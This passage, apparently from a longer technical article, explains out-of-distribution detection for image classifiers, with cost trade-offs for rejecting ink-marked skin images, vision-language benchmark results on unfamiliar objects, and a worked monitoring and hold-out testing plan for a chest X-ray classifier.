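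With such a sample, the choice depends on how harmful an error is compared with a needless referral to a doctor. Suppose the skin classifier is 85% accurate on clean images, and its accuracy falls by the measured amounts to 76% with black ink and 65% with purple ink. Rejecting 100 images with purple ink prevents 35 errors but discards 65 correct answers, so it is worthwhile if an error is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as a needless referral. For black ink, the threshold is about 3.2 times. A clinic that considers an error 2.5 times as harmful should reject images with purple ink and accept those with black ink. The clinic has to make this decision before it tests a detector, because otherwise it can't say which alarms are correct.

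### Where the comparison with emitters breaks down

The claim that a signal came from "none of these 35 ships" is precise and can be checked. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable list, because people can ask it about almost anything. Many developers also don't disclose their training data, so an outsider can't confirm that a test source is new. Anthony and colleagues left large pre-trained models such as CLIP out of their study because these had probably been trained on the public test images or similar ones.

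Lin and colleagues faced the same problem but defined unfamiliarity differently. They built about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contains an object from a common category. Many of the objects are minor details in the scene or have an unusual form. Two image-text models scored how well each object's name matched the image, and the questions that both models marked as unfamiliar formed the hard set.

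Ten vision-language models answered 85% to 93% of ordinary items correctly, but only 58% to 69% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o fell from 92% to 65%. All ten models are well behind current ones, which may do better. The selection also favoured items that were difficult for other models, so the test can't separate unfamiliar images from merely hard ones. Still, it shows that a model that usually recognises a category in ordinary items can fail to recognise other examples of it.

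Familiar parts can also form something new. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cup whose parts resemble those of a basket, a known class. A detector that scores small patches separately has no information about how they fit together. One that summarises the whole image can also miss the difference, because a few prominent features dominate the summary.

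An unfamiliarity score isn't designed to catch errors unrelated to novelty, so a low score doesn't mean that the classifier's answer is right. For example, a classifier may miss a tumour on a chest X-ray because the tumour is faint, even if the X-ray came from a well-tested scanner.

### Listing sources instead of classes

These differences matter less if the operator lists where inputs come from instead of everything they might contain. A company usually knows which hospitals, scanners or customers it serves, and which tools, such as a search engine or a database, supply text to its assistant. Saghir similarly defines an input as out of distribution if it differs from the deployment reference, whether or not the model's original training data included it. The operator chooses that reference, so the list can be exact even if the model's developer discloses nothing.

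A source list also makes hold-out tests possible again. The operator can't remove a hospital from the data another company used to train the model, but can leave that hospital out of the reference set, any further training and the choice of threshold. Images made after the model's release are the safest test material, because they can't have been in its original training data.

"Unknown" then means only that nobody has tested the system on that source, which is a weaker meaning than it has for a transmitter. The model may still handle the source correctly, for example if a new hospital uses the same scanner as ten known ones. The operator also still needs a score computed from the input, because a list of known sources can't show when one of them changes, such as when an existing customer starts writing in another language.

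### A monitoring plan for an X-ray classifier

Suppose a company sells a classifier that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and has images from 20 hospitals. It first decides which changes in the input the classifier should handle. It might want the classifier to give results for adults at any hospital with an approved scanner model, but to send side views, children's X-rays and images of other body parts to a radiologist without giving a result. It could measure the classifier's accuracy on patients with pacemakers before deciding how to handle their X-rays.

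The company then sets aside all data from four hospitals for one final test. It trains four trial versions of the classifier on the other 16, leaving out a different group of four each time to serve as unknown sources, and uses the results to choose the training method and the unfamiliarity score. It trains the final version on all 16. Some of the held-out hospitals should have scanner models absent from training, because otherwise the test covers new patients but not new equipment. The company also has to remove patients who appear at more than one hospital, since duplicates distorted the cattle test.

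Even if the classifier is accurate enough at all four final hospitals, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of hospitals where it would fail is still 53%. Success at all 16 other hospitals would lower the limit to 17%, but that figure would apply to the training method, not the finished classifier. Both figures assume that the hospitals are a random sample of future customers.

The company also needs images that the system should reject. A new product has no record of the unsuitable inputs it will receive. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes this problem for chatbots. The company can start with side views, other body parts and artefacts of varying brightness, then add real examples as they arrive. It should also check whether a simple property, such as average brightness, separates suitable from unsuitable images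 almost as well as the detector does. If so, it should repeat the test on images that are similar in that property.

For each X-ray, the log should include:

- the hospital, the date, and the scanner's model, serial number and software version
- the classifier's version, its logits and features, and the unfamiliarity score
- the radiologist's reading and, when available, the confirmed diagnosis

Storing the features lets the company try a new score on old images later without running the classifier again.

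An image file's header normally contains much of the information about the scanner. Anthony and colleagues point out that this metadata can identify a new device or site but not a visual artefact. The company can therefore use a simple lookup to detect a new scanner, and the unfamiliarity score to detect artefacts and other changes in the image. Headers can be wrong, so the company should investigate if a supposedly known scanner suddenly produces many unfamiliar images.

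To notice such changes, it should group results by scanner and software version. If 5% of images from a normal scanner trigger an alarm, a batch of 200 should produce about ten alarms, and only about one batch in 100 should produce more than 17. This calculation assumes independent errors, so several images of one patient should count once. A running sum like the one for ships would also work for changes that affect a whole scanner. Alarms on individual images are still needed for cases such as a single X-ray with an unusual implant.

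The company should check the classifier and its threshold after certain events and at regular intervals:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A hospital joins | Measure accuracy on confirmed local cases and set a threshold |
| A hospital changes a scanner or its software | Repeat both steps for that scanner |
| The company updates the classifier | Repeat the hold-out tests and compare the scores again |
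| Alarms from one scanner increase | Have a radiologist check a sample before changing the threshold |
| Nothing obvious changes | Check a random sample of accepted images every few months |

It should calibrate only on images that a radiologist has confirmed as suitable.

A new threshold can restore the intended false-alarm rate, but it doesn't show whether the classifier's answers are right. To check this at a new hospital, the company can first run the classifier without showing doctors its results and compare them with radiologists' readings. If 5% of 300 patients have enlarged hearts, the comparison includes only 15 such cases. Even if the classifier finds all 15, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 18%. If it finds all of 60 cases, the limit falls to 5%, so the company should collect extra positive cases instead of relying on the first few hundred patients.

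Regulators may ask for more. Anthony and colleagues note that recent US and EU guidance highlights the need for machine-learning systems to handle out-of-distribution inputs. The company has to check the current rules wherever it sells the product.

With this evidence, the company can publish the classifier's accuracy at each of the four final hospitals, along with the dates, scanner models and numbers of patients. It can also state what share of side views or images with a particular artefact the detector caught, and at what false-alarm rate. It can't claim that the classifier works at every hospital or that the detector catches every unsuitable image. The company needs recent confirmed diagnoses from a particular hospital to show that accuracy hasn't fallen there, because a lack of alarms doesn't prove it.
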